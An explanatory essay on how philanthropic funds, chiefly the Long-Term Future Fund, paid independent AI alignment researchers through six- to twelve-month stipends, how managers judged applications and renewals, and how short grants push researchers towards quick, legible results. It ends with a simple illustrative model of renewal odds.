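# Six- to twelve-month grants to independent alignment researchers, and the pressure to show legible results

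## Who paid independent alignment researchers, and on what terms

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Most alignment researchers draw a salary from an AI company, a university or a nonprofit institute. Independent alignment researchers work without an employer, alone or in loose teams, and usually live on grants from philanthropic funds. From 2017 onwards, the usual grant covered about six to twelve months of living costs for one person, with no promise of another. Researchers who wanted to continue had to apply for a renewal, which the fund decided on separately.

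Independent alignment researchers need grants because hardly anyone else will pay for their work. Alignment theory produces nothing to sell. A university post normally requires a doctorate and a department interested in the same questions, and alignment organisations have more good applicants than places.

Work is *legible* when an outsider can quickly recognise it as good, as with a finished paper or a working tool. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), used the word for the way governments simplify and standardise land, names and towns so that distant officials can count, tax and manage them. Grantmakers use it more loosely, for progress they can see and check. A researcher whose grant ends in June has a reason to pick work that a funder can judge by spring. This incentive is called legibility pressure, and its strength depends mainly on who held the money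 and what terms they offered.

### A fund run in spare hours

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was among the first funders to make small grants to individuals, and for years it was an obvious place for independent researchers to apply. It was part of EA Funds, a set of pooled donation funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The LTFF focused on humanity's long-run future, which in practice came to mean mainly the risks from AI. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, it made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total.

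The Long-Term Future Fund had almost no full-time staff. Asya Bergal joined as a fund manager, evaluating applications, in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she wrote that managers generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week on top of their main jobs, and that EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. When she joined, five managers ran three rounds a year, each with roughly 50 applications and about $450,000 to give away.

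In 2021 the fund dropped the rounds and let anyone apply at any time. Bergal considered this the biggest change she had pushed for, and guessed that it brought in good applicants whom other funders missed because of fixed deadlines or narrower briefs. She also made public write-ups optional for grantees, so counts based on those write-ups may miss some grants. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) announced both changes and listed 18 grants. One typical grant gave James Bernardi $28,320 for eight months' salary to do technical safety research alongside a doctoral student at Oxford.

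In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. People working in their spare time were now making nearly eight times as many grants, and decisions slowed down. A later section covers the effects on grantees.

Fund managers wrote in their advertisement *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* that relying on part-timers made the fund less reliable and consistent, and that they never seemed to have time to give grantees regular, detailed feedback. Independent researchers had no manager and often no colleagues, so their next application may well have been the main time a funder looked closely at their work. A former manager commented on Bergal's post that one reason for not returning was that the fund moved money "primarily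 within existing social circles", with relatively little supervision.

### 327 grants in sixteen months

The fullest public record of the fund's giving covers January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund recommended $13.0 million over those sixteen months and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half when excluding desk rejections (applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation).

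The mean grant was about $37,000. This doesn't show what individual researchers received, because the list includes organisations as well as individuals, and grants for much more than living costs. The Centre for the Governance of AI received $401,537 for salaries and overheads. SERI MATS (later just MATS), a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, received $316,000. At the other end, one student received $745 to take part in a machine learning course, and other grants paid for laptops, conference travel and a novel. Some of the money went to biosecurity, nuclear risk and forecasting.

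*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the following eleven months, when the LTFF paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants. The mean grant hardly changed, at about $38,000, but the acceptance rate, calculated the same way, fell from 37.4% to 19.3% during a funding shortage. The two periods account for 468 grants, more than half of all the fund ever made, so most of what is known about LTFF stipends comes from 27 unusual months.

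### How long a stipend lasted

Both payout reports have a table with a one-line description of each public grant, and many of these descriptions state how long the money was to last. Neither report breaks down its grants by length. In the table from Bergal and colleagues, 61 entries use the words "research stipend" and state a length in months or years. The table from Zhang and colleagues uses looser wording, so the count of 54 there includes any entry worded as a stipend with a stated length.

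| Stated length | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 8 |
| 4 months | 6 | 13 |
| 6 months | 25 | 21 |
| 9 months | 1 | 0 |
| 12 months | 14 | 7 |
| Other | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 61 | 54 |

Six months was the most common and the median stipend length in both periods. Only two of the 115 stipends ran for more than a year, one for fourteen months and one for two years. The usual phrase "six to twelve months" slightly overstates the length of stipends in the later period, when 28 of 54 fell in that range, compared with 43 of 61 in the earlier period. The number of four-month awards more than doubled, and several paid for people to extend projects they had begun at MATS.

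These are hand counts based on short grant descriptions. They cover all the fund's topics, so they include a few stipends for work on pathogens or nuclear weapons, and they also include people who were mainly studying. They miss some alignment grants because of how the descriptions are worded. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for 18 months of alignment research, mostly on corrigibility (whether an AI system will accept correction from its operators), and John Burden received $209,501 for two years of technical safety research. Neither is counted, because the first entry says "support" and the second "funding". Another 52 grantees in the earlier period and 13 in the later one asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

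Applicants wrote most of these descriptions themselves, and fund managers only occasionally adjusted them. An entry of "6-month stipend" therefore shows the length someone asked for and got, but not whether the funder wanted six months or applicants asked for six because they had seen others get it.

Some researchers received more than one grant, so the length of a grant doesn't show how long they were funded. The LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. It gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2020 and again in 2021, $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship for twelve months, and $220,000 in 2023 as a full stipend for a year. The two-year grant in the table went to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to alignment that draws on learning theory. Her $100,000 covered half her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that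 does theoretical alignment research, paid the rest.

### What a stipend was worth

In an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, explained how managers set grant amounts. The manager assigned to an application first estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work. The manager then compared about 70% of that figure with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered an adjustment based on factors such as the applicant's track record, and was more willing to adjust down than up. The chair and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

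An applicant who could have earned $150,000 a year in industry would have had a benchmark of $105,000, or $52,500 for six months. Grantees had to use that money to cover costs an employer would otherwise carry. Parikh wrote that grantees went without benefits such as health insurance, office space and operational support, and acknowledged that a stipend often offered less financial security than a job. In return, the fund expected full-time work.

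Oliver Habryka, a long-serving manager, described the 70% figure in the same report as a compromise. He thought much lower pay would lose talented people to industry, while much higher pay would attract people who wanted LTFF money because they expected little supervision and thought they could "get away without a ton of legible progress". The fund had few means of supervising anyone, so paying less helped keep out applicants who were in it for the money. Habryka also thought self-employed people should generally receive 20 to 40% more than employees to cover their extra costs. On one reading, the two rules nearly cancel out. He admitted that he no longer knew what the right principle was after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a big source of money for the field.

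The amounts paid varied widely. Of the 25 six-month research stipends in the earlier period, 22 went to one person each. These had a median of $35,000 and ranged from $6,000, for a researcher in Buenos Aires, to $70,000. The 14 twelve-month stipends had a median of $96,000 and ranged from $10,000 to $220,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because some include equipment or other expenses and some of the work was part-time, but people with year-long grants seem to have received more per month. They included both newcomers and established researchers such as Turner and John Wentworth. Wentworth received $180,000 to work on his theory of natural abstractions, and one anonymous newcomer received $110,000 to learn the field in preparation for a job in it.

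That last case shows that the fund was not always trying to create independent researchers. Its eligibility criteria favoured people starting or changing careers, and some managers regarded independence as second best. Thomas Larsen evaluated Joseph Bloom's application for $50,000 to study the internal circuits of a type of AI model called a decision transformer. He thought well of the work but urged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations too, since he believed that people generally got more done there. He expected that none of them would hire Bloom, because the jobs were so competitive, and in that case paying him to work alone seemed a good use of the money. Parikh noted that SERI MATS offered its graduates fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship would, and that many of them went on to LTFF grants. At least some grantees were using a short grant to support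 themselves while they waited for a job, which makes it less surprising that it looked like temporary money.

### Open Philanthropy and the smaller funders

Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It supported individuals directly through programmes for people building careers, including an earlier one called Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future. A set of awards in February 2022 came to about $4.8 million over two years, according to a page of the same name on Longterm Wiki, an aggregator that copied the funder's own grant record.

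The programme still open in mid-2026 is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which has also absorbed a separate biosecurity scholarship. People in any country and at any career stage can apply at any time. The short application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, and a transcript if there is one. The grants are about as long as the LTFF's. Examples include a software engineer funded for three months to earn information security qualifications, a physics PhD funded for six months for a self-taught machine learning course and some interpretability projects, and a professor on a one-year sabbatical. Grantees must report other income they receive during the grant, and the funder may then change the amount or the dates.

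Independent researchers who apply have to explain how the funded activity will help them into a career that could reduce catastrophic risks. Six months of interpretability projects easily meet this requirement because they lead towards such a career. A third year of solitary theory seems harder to justify, though the rules don't forbid it. The four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles all moved towards institutions. One joined the UK's AI Security Institute, one the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the fourth began a doctorate at Cambridge. The funder chose whom to profile, so these examples are better evidence of what it hopes the programme will do than of what usually happens. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* also suggests that the aim is to bring people into the field, since it places career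 support in a fund for building up the field, separate from the organisation's main AI fund.

Open Philanthropy may have influenced independent researchers mostly through the LTFF. It supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the LTFF. She said that one funder's decision implied nothing about the other's, and there is no reason to doubt that they judged applications separately. Still, a researcher who applied to both was to a considerable extent asking the same donors twice. The LTFF's managers wanted more independence from Open Philanthropy. As a transitional measure in 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its usual grants to the fund with a two-to-one match for small donors, up to $3.5 million. Zhang and colleagues reported that the match was completely filled and that the two organisations had kept more distance since August of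 that year.

Researchers could also apply to other funders, some of which drew on the same few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also gave the LTFF $675,000 through it in 2021. It uses a procedure called the S-process, in which evaluators rank projects and funders decide how far to rely on each evaluator. Lightspeed Grants, which ran in 2023, used the same procedure with an emphasis on speed. Manifund is a website where people post projects publicly and donors choose among them. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that started with $200,000 from the LTFF.

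### Why the fund closed

The managers closed the LTFF in 2026. Its outgoing head gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* and said his colleagues might not agree with all of them.

One reason was that the fund had become less necessary. When it started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders had high-volume programmes for technical research and career changes, and new donors with money from AI companies were looking for ways to give away billions. The managers also had other work. Habryka, for example, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

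The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the sort of work it funded and a few hours a week on grants. Its outgoing head thought that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own, and so find it hard to back promising but unfashionable ideas. So he could not simply hire a professional staff and carry on. He also believed that the fund's track record reflected the judgement of particular people, so he did not want to pass on the name.

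The remaining reason was legal, and it directly concerns independent researchers. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and the grants he had been most excited about often created the most legal risk for it. His examples were grants to individuals rather than organisations, grants to companies, and work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Bergal and colleagues had already added three appendices at their lawyers' request in 2023, on the size of stipends, on eligibility, and on why paying people to study served a charitable purpose.

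It is hard to say how much weight this deserves. He gave no figures, and he said most of what the fund paid for was comfortably within what the charity could do. Many LTFF grants went to individuals, so the ordinary six-month stipend is very unlikely to have been the main problem. He also called the charity's caution reasonable and said his own unwillingness to live with it was a matter of preference. Still, it seems clear that an unusual grant to one person causes a charity more trouble than its size would suggest.

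The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Three-quarters was to go to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up to replace the LTFF. Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund both accept applications from individuals, on terms that differ from the LTFF's.

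## What grantmakers look at, and the posts and quick results that supply it

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) chose grantees in the few hours a week they could spare, and some of the applicants were strangers to them. So a lot depended on what an applicant could show them in that time. The managers explained how they decided in their payout reports and in a four-day public question session in December 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

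### From application to vote

Managers began with the desk rejections, which made up about a quarter of all applications in 2022 and early 2023, judging by the acceptance rates. In the question session, a manager said these projects usually had little to do with the long-term future, and gave the example of a request to support a local recycling charity.

One manager then took charge of each remaining application. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the LTFF's managers planned to keep making grants part-time, works in much the same way. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, this manager assesses the benefits, drawbacks and cost in writing and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average clears a threshold, which the fund expected to set between 2.5 and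 3. Reviewers then check what the managers know less about, mainly charity law, and almost every approved grant passes this review.

In 2020 the LTFF used the same scale, where zero meant no impact and 2.5 was the pass mark. Its earlier decisions were less formal, combining independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

Averaging helped applications that divided the managers. If five managers scored an application 5, 5, 2, 1 and 0, the average would be 2.6 and the grant would pass, although three of them scored it below the bar. An application with scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would average 2.4 and fail, although nobody disliked it. A keen minority could therefore get an odd project funded, as long as nobody was strongly against it.

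The Long-Term Future Fund's scores were rough. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that managers mostly estimated how likely a grant was to reach the funding threshold, and took less care over the score when an application was clearly above or below it. Extra evidence probably mattered most for borderline applicants, because managers scored them more carefully.

Grantmakers could look at only as much evidence as their time allowed. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), guest manager Ozzie Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate well. He said funders usually have a rough idea of how many hours a grant of a given size deserves. For a part-time manager, ten hours was between one and three weeks' work.

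When asked in 2020 whether they recorded in advance what they would want to see from a grant after some months, for example before renewing it, managers said they had done so only informally. Habryka, who also worked on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, had tried making forecasts about his own projects there. A useful set took him at least five to ten hours, and he doubted that the fund could do this for many grants. Grantees therefore started work with no written standard for renewal and had to guess what would persuade the managers.

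Lightcone Commons uses the S-process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's ranking procedure, instead of a vote among managers. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, funders who want the same project split its cost, and the organisers planned to hold a funding round about every three months.

### What first-time applicants showed

The 2021 payout report covers 27 grants and gives long reasons for most of them. It is the best evidence of what mattered to managers, but they explained only the grants they made, so readers can't check whether rejected applicants had offered similar evidence. Managers also showed the text to grantees before publishing it and took the grantees' wishes into account.

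Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent research while he moved from theoretical computer science into alignment. His doctorate was in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, didn't know that field well enough to judge Shimi's papers. Gleave could see that they had appeared in reasonable venues, one of them apparently top-tier, but that other researchers had cited the work only six times.

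So Gleave relied mainly on what Shimi had written about AI since then, including a number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a public site for technical discussion of alignment. Gleave particularly liked a literature review on what it means for a system to pursue goals, known as goal-directedness. He thought it was an excellent introduction with a useful classification of the motives behind the research. The review was also good evidence for this grant, because Shimi planned to write more reviews and to work on a formal account of goal-directedness.

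The posts alone were not enough. Gleave held long-term independent research to a fairly high standard because he thought few people could be productive in isolation. He was reassured that Shimi had research experience from his doctorate and was looking for a job at an organisation. Evan Hubinger, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher and guest manager, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

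Marc-Everin Carauleanu had much less to show. He asked for $2,491 to write a paper or blog post on how altruism evolved in humans and what alignment researchers could learn from it. Hubinger, who evaluated the request, found that Carauleanu had done little previous work on AI safety. He supported it because he thought the question showed good research taste, and because he had spoken with Carauleanu and already knew his collaborator. The small sum also slightly lowered the standard the request had to meet. In effect, the fund was paying for a first piece of public work, which Carauleanu could have used to support a larger application.

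Logan Strohl received $80,000 with only one post of a planned series online. Strohl was developing a method of patient observation for making progress on questions that researchers don't yet know how to approach. Habryka thought it quite likely that the project would produce little of value. But he had worked with Strohl at workshops, had found many of Strohl's older posts valuable, and had many very positive references for Strohl. He even approved of the plan to work closely with a few researchers instead of writing long theoretical posts.

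When a physicist asked in 2020 how the LTFF judged people from other fields, Bergal said she didn't expect them to have a record in AI safety. She checked whether their earlier work was impressive by the standards of its own field, and looked at credentials and references. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and to her impression after talking to the applicant. She set a lower bar for newcomers than for research proposals from people she already knew, reasoning that if one turned out to be good, the fund had in some sense paid for a lifetime of research.

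By 2023 the trial period had become close to a standard offer. A guest manager told a would-be applicant that the LTFF was often keen to give people grants of about six months to try alignment research, at 70% of industry pay. The manager said that pay sometimes rose to the market rate after a good first grant, depending partly on the quality of the research, but that 70% was the norm. The fund could continue its support if grantees seemed to be doing well, but the manager did not define "doing well". Anyone who wanted to avoid a gap in pay had to apply again with less than six months of work to show.

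### What changed at renewal

Gleave said in the 2020 session that renewals generally had to meet a higher standard than first grants. The fund practised hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will be big successes. A first grant could therefore go to a long shot, but managers did not want to pay again for something that clearly wasn't working.

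Gleave gave two conditions for renewal. The applicant had to be making strong progress, and independent work had to remain their best option. The second condition could count against successful researchers, because a strong year improved their chances of being hired. Gleave liked to see a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives at universities and other institutions, and were more willing to fund independent work for longer.

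In a separate exchange, one manager denied that the LTFF was sceptical of independent researchers and said that almost no other funder had supported as many. But the manager also thought independent research was a trap for certain people, who wasted their abilities on it and sometimes had a bad time. Another six months could harm such a person, so a refusal sometimes reflected concern for the applicant as well as a judgement of the work.

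Every grantee had to report how they had spent the money. Managers looked closely at the research only when a grantee applied for more funding, because most grants were too small to justify a detailed review. The three renewals below, all from the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, show that even these reviews varied a good deal.

Tegan McCaslin received $80,401, her third grant for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, supported it mainly because of what she had produced with the first two: a finished report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning (the training of large neural networks). He had read the report before and skimmed the draft. He found the questions ambitious and neglected, though he thought both projects had too few data points for strong conclusions. Eth still had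 doubts about whether independent research was a good setting for her, and suggested that she share more intermediate work, for instance on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

Alexander Turner's $30,000 renewal got much less scrutiny. He worked on impact measures, which score how much an AI system disturbs its surroundings so that designers can discourage side effects. When Habryka first evaluated Turner in 2019, he doubted that this research would help with the core problems, but he was impressed that Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked readers what to study next and written up his ideas early. Habryka said he would probably not have recommended the grant without hearing from researchers he trusted who were excited about the work. By 2021 he was satisfied with Turner's output, had more good references and did little new checking.

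Habryka still disagreed with much of Turner's direction when he recommended the $220,000 stipend in 2023. He argued that it was more important to encourage work that proved him partly wrong about an approach than work whose effects he could already predict. Hubinger made a related argument in 2021, saying that researchers with a good record, such as John Wentworth, should have "a sort of tenure" even if managers didn't share their enthusiasm. At least these two managers were trying not to push proven researchers towards safe projects. But researchers had to pass at least one ordinary evaluation before they could benefit.

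Public writing counted most explicitly in David Manheim's case. When he received a grant in 2019, Habryka wrote that he wasn't excited about the particular project but trusted Manheim's judgement. A major reason for the grant was that Manheim took part in public discussion, so others could engage with his ideas. Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant without that record, and would have been fairly hesitant to fund Manheim again if Manheim had stopped. Posting was therefore close to a condition of further support, though Habryka left him free to choose his projects. In 2021, Manheim received $80,000 for a group project on how the risks from AI fit together.

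The grant that most clearly rewarded quick results went to someone outside alignment research. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to spend a year studying practical ways to protect people and make them more productive, such as better air quality. A committee drawn from several funders gave him half and made the rest depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds at the time and explained the grant, liked that Jacobson's milestones focused on delivering concrete output quickly. The LTFF paid half of each instalment. This arrangement was unusual among the 27 grants in the report, but many six-month stipends had much the same effect because researchers had to apply again for more funding.

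### How it looked to applicants

In May 2023 a software engineer who hoped to do alignment research full-time wrote an essay explaining why he hadn't managed it yet. He needed a grant or a job to pay for rent and food, and anyone offering either would first want evidence that he knew what he was doing, which almost by definition had to be legible. The usual advice was to post ideas on a blog or on LessWrong and discuss other people's work until he had enough evidence.

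He saw several problems with this advice. He was most interested in Wentworth's theory of abstraction, and feared that a good idea in that area might also help companies build more powerful AI systems. If he kept such an idea private to avoid possible harm, he would have nothing to show. Notes on technical reading would mostly be evidence that he was conscientious. The abilities he thought most relevant, such as learning quickly and having original ideas, were hard to demonstrate on a CV. He was also trying to write after a full day's work, with poor sleep and an attention disorder.

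Readers disagreed about the danger of publishing. One pointed him to the argument that research too dangerous to publish is usually not worth doing, because unpublished work quickly loses its value. He answered that some work might be both dangerous and necessary. The dispute is hard to settle in general, but it probably affected few applicants, since most newcomers have made no dangerous discoveries.

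He may have overestimated the evidence he needed. The guest manager described the six-month trial grant in reply to this essay and encouraged him to apply. Managers had also said in the 2020 session that many people wrongly assumed they weren't good enough. But money was tighter by 2023, and he couldn't judge his chances before applying from the two things Bergal had weighted most heavily, a good proposal and a good conversation.

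Posting was not always the usual route to a grant. In 2019 a reader of the fund's reports noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers it had funded in its April and August rounds had little or no online presence. Turner and Manheim were the only exceptions he knew of. He would have picked people who wrote interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as Wentworth.

A manager replied that he was usually excited when an active online contributor applied, but that few had. Some grantees had come to the fund through another manager, Alex Zhu, who had done a lot of networking. One of the people the reader had named said he had barely applied, partly because he knew hardly anyone in the field who could be a reference. He suspected that frequent posters were often isolated, and posted because they had no colleagues to give them feedback.

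Personal contacts and public writing could therefore partly substitute for each other. Strohl could get a grant mostly on references, and so presumably could some of the unknown grantees of 2019. Applicants without contacts had to show managers the work itself, so they probably felt the most pressure to post. Shimi and Wentworth both had long public records when they received their grants in 2021, which suggests that the kind of applicants the reader had in mind did eventually apply.

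### What a post can show

A grant manager can read a post or a small experiment in an hour and look at the comments, where specialists may already have found any mistakes. Others can also try to reproduce an experiment's result. A post or experiment is evidence of ability if a weak researcher would have struggled to produce it.

Managers could more easily see that work existed than that it was good. Habryka ran into this problem with the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work together on research projects. Everyone at its second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, which he called a very positive sign. But he found no comments on the work from alignment researchers, perhaps because most of it was in formats that took a long time to read or test, and he was unsure whether the participants had received any useful feedback.

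Dense theory causes a similar problem. When Habryka recommended Vanessa Kosoy's two-year grant, he had engaged relatively little with her main research programme and hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him simply. He relied more on references and on her comments on other subjects in online discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of alignment.

A post is also weak evidence that a question matters. Bergal said that she mostly turned down serious applications because the project wouldn't be valuable enough even if done well, and secondarily because she doubted the applicant's ability. A well-written post can remove doubts about ability without showing that the project is valuable. It also shows little about whether the author can keep going through months without results, and researchers rarely write up the approaches they abandoned.

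Posting has benefits besides impressing funders. Turner got advice on what to learn, and his later explanations made his ideas easier for others to use. Eth thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved, and that if she posted more of it along the way, more people would find it and perhaps offer feedback. A public record can also persuade a future employer or collaborator who has never heard of the LTFF, even after the grant ends.

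Fund managers had to justify their choices to donors, who knew much less than they did. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, a questioner suspected that this was making managers choose safer grants. One manager defended some legibility because it kept the fund accountable and helped it raise money, and added that the fund could pass hard-to-explain projects to private donors. Another thought that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants and that this had lost the fund much of its value. An applicant with an unusual project could therefore convince a manager who would still find the grant awkward to defend in public.

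No study appears to have measured whether independent researchers publish more, or publish different things, as a renewal approaches. Someone could attempt one by comparing the LTFF's published grant lists with the dates of forum posts. It would be hard to separate the effect of the coming decision from the ordinary habit of writing up a six-month project in its sixth month. For now, the claim that renewals change output rests on what managers and researchers have said and on reasoning about incentives.

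### A post that asked for payment afterwards

Funders who find it hard to predict which research will succeed can instead pay for work that already has. Chris Leong sought this kind of funding on Manifund in 2023 for a LessWrong post he had already published, *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Solutions*, which urged people to look for surprisingly easy ways to make progress.

Leong argued that the post was much easier to judge after publication than before. He didn't have enough money to keep working for long, so a payment would fund more alignment work. The post had taken him only about half a day, but he had written many others that attracted less attention, so he presented the request as payment for a hit. He thought the post would be worth more than he was asking if it had over a 2% chance of leading someone to a result as good as those it described.

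He also worked out what payment would make him write more. If a full day's work gave a post a 20% chance of becoming a hit, he would need five days on average for each hit, so a hit would have to cover about a week's living costs. On this basis he considered lowering his minimum to $700. For the upper limit, he imagined someone who could write ten high-quality posts a year and earn a third of their income that way. At $2,000 each, the posts would bring in $20,000 of a $60,000 income.

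Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold Markets, liked the idea of paying for work after it was done, but AI safety wasn't his speciality and he couldn't tell whether the post was worth $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The strongest signals he could find were its fairly high karma (its score from readers' votes) and Joseph Bloom's engagement with it. He put in $100 and said he would consider more if someone gave him better evidence.

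Bloom, the interpretability researcher whom the LTFF had funded to study decision transformers, then commented himself. Chen had counted his interest as a point in the post's favour, but Bloom found the post redundant as a way of getting people excited about this kind of research, and didn't think the field was short of ambitious, optimistic people. He wanted to see more results like the ones Leong had described, but doubted that paying people to promote them on LessWrong was the best use of funds.

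Paying afterwards spared Chen from predicting whether Leong would write a popular post, but he still needed a specialist to help him decide whether a popular post was valuable. Leong thought his own post might be overrated because its optimistic message was likely to be popular. He said that a scheme for rewarding hits couldn't rely mainly on upvotes, because people would manipulate the voting and authors would start to write whatever won votes.

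## How a renewal date changes the choice of project

Suppose a researcher who has just received six months' pay is choosing between a small experiment that should give a result within a few months and a theory that may need a year and a half. The researcher thinks the theory matters more, but would also like to have an income next year. A small model can illustrate how much the renewal date affects this choice, but its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates.

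### One renewal decision

If a grant lasts L months and the researcher applies for renewal d months before it ends, the funder sees w = L − d months of work. With d = 2, a researcher on a six-month grant has four months to produce something. Two months is a plausible allowance for the LTFF, whose median response time was 29 days in the sixteen months covered by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. Some decisions came late, which a later section discusses.

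Each project takes a random time, averaging τ (tau) months, to give a result that an outsider can judge. The model uses an exponential distribution, so the chance of a result in the coming month is the same however long the researcher has already worked. The chance of having a result by the time of the application is F = 1 − exp(−w/τ).

The funder renews with probability q1 if there is a result and q0 if there isn't. If F is the probability of a result, the chance of renewal is q0 + (q1 − q0)F.

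Suppose the chance of renewal is 0.8 with a result (q1) and 0.3 without one (q0), and that the quick project takes three months on average and the slow one eighteen. After four months, the quick project has a 74% chance of a result and the slow one 20%, so the researcher's chance of renewal is 0.67 with the quick project and 0.40 with the slow one.

The funder in this model values both kinds of result equally and would renew either researcher at the same rate once they had a result. The slow project does worse only because the renewal application is due in month four.

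The difference compounds with each renewal. A researcher who wants to work for two years on six-month grants has to pass three renewals, and the chance of passing all three is 0.30 with quick projects and 0.06 with slow ones. These figures assume that the funder looks at only four months of work each time. If it also counted results from the last two months of the previous grant, the chances would be 0.36 and 0.08.

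Promising a higher chance of renewal for success does little to encourage slow projects. Even if the funder guaranteed renewal to anyone whose slow project had worked, the chance of renewal on the slow project at six months would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44, because four out of five researchers who chose it would have no result yet.

### Longer grants and more tolerant funders

That leaves the funder two options. It can make the grant longer, or it can get better at judging unfinished work, so that a good researcher without a result is more likely to be renewed. In the model, better judgement means a higher q0. The table compares the two options, and its last column gives the chance that the slow project succeeds before the money stops, if the researcher sticks with it and gives up at the first refusal.

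| Grant length | q0 | Renewal, quick project | Renewal, slow project | Slow project succeeds in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 24 months | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Doubling the grant from six months to twelve doesn't narrow the gap between the projects, which is 0.27 in both cases, because both researchers happen to gain equally from the extra time. The gap is widest when the funder sees about six and a half months of work, which corresponds to a grant of eight or nine months. With much shorter grants hardly anyone has a result, and with much longer ones the slow project catches up. So in this example the usual six to twelve months is about the worst range for someone choosing between the two projects, though other values of τ would shift that range.

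In this example, lengthening the grant from six months to two years cuts the gap to 0.15. Keeping the six-month grant but judging unfinished work better (raising q0 to 0.6) cuts it slightly more, to 0.11.

The number of renewals matters to the researcher as well as the gap at any one of them. A two-year grant has no renewals, while a researcher on six-month grants has to pass three in the same period, and even with q0 at 0.6 the chance of doing so on slow projects is only 0.26. This is why the slow project succeeds in time more often with the long grant (0.80) than with the tolerant funder (0.50). A researcher set on finishing the theory should therefore prefer the long grant, though it requires the funder to commit two years of money before seeing anything.

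### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is reputation. It ignores applicants' track records, whereas grant managers remembered what people had done before. The Long-Term Future Fund justified John Wentworth's $35,000 grant in 2021 by the quantity and quality of his earlier work. For someone like him, q0 was presumably close to q1, so the renewal date can't have mattered much. The model fits people on their first or second grant better.

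Savings and outside job offers also weaken the pressure. A researcher with a year's expenses in the bank can carry on after a refusal, and one with a standing job offer has less to lose. The people freest to make slow conceptual bets may therefore be those who depend least on the grant, and they aren't necessarily the ones with the best ideas.

Theorists can also publish parts of a project, such as a definition, a literature review or an account of why an approach failed. If the researcher with the slow project could publish, every six months on average, something a funder can judge, the chance of renewal on a six-month grant would rise from 0.40 to 0.54.

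The researcher could also split the time equally between the two projects. This gives a renewal chance of 0.57, more than halfway from 0.40 to 0.67, but the theory then takes three years on average instead of eighteen months. Many sensible people probably choose this compromise.

These omissions mostly make the renewal date look more harmful than it is, but two others make it look less harmful. The exponential distribution gives the slow project some chance of success from the first week, although a real theory may need months of groundwork before success is possible. The model also assumes that the funder recognises a result when it sees one. Oliver Habryka had difficulty finding anyone who could explain Vanessa Kosoy's research to him in simple terms, which suggests that this assumption is too favourable to theory.

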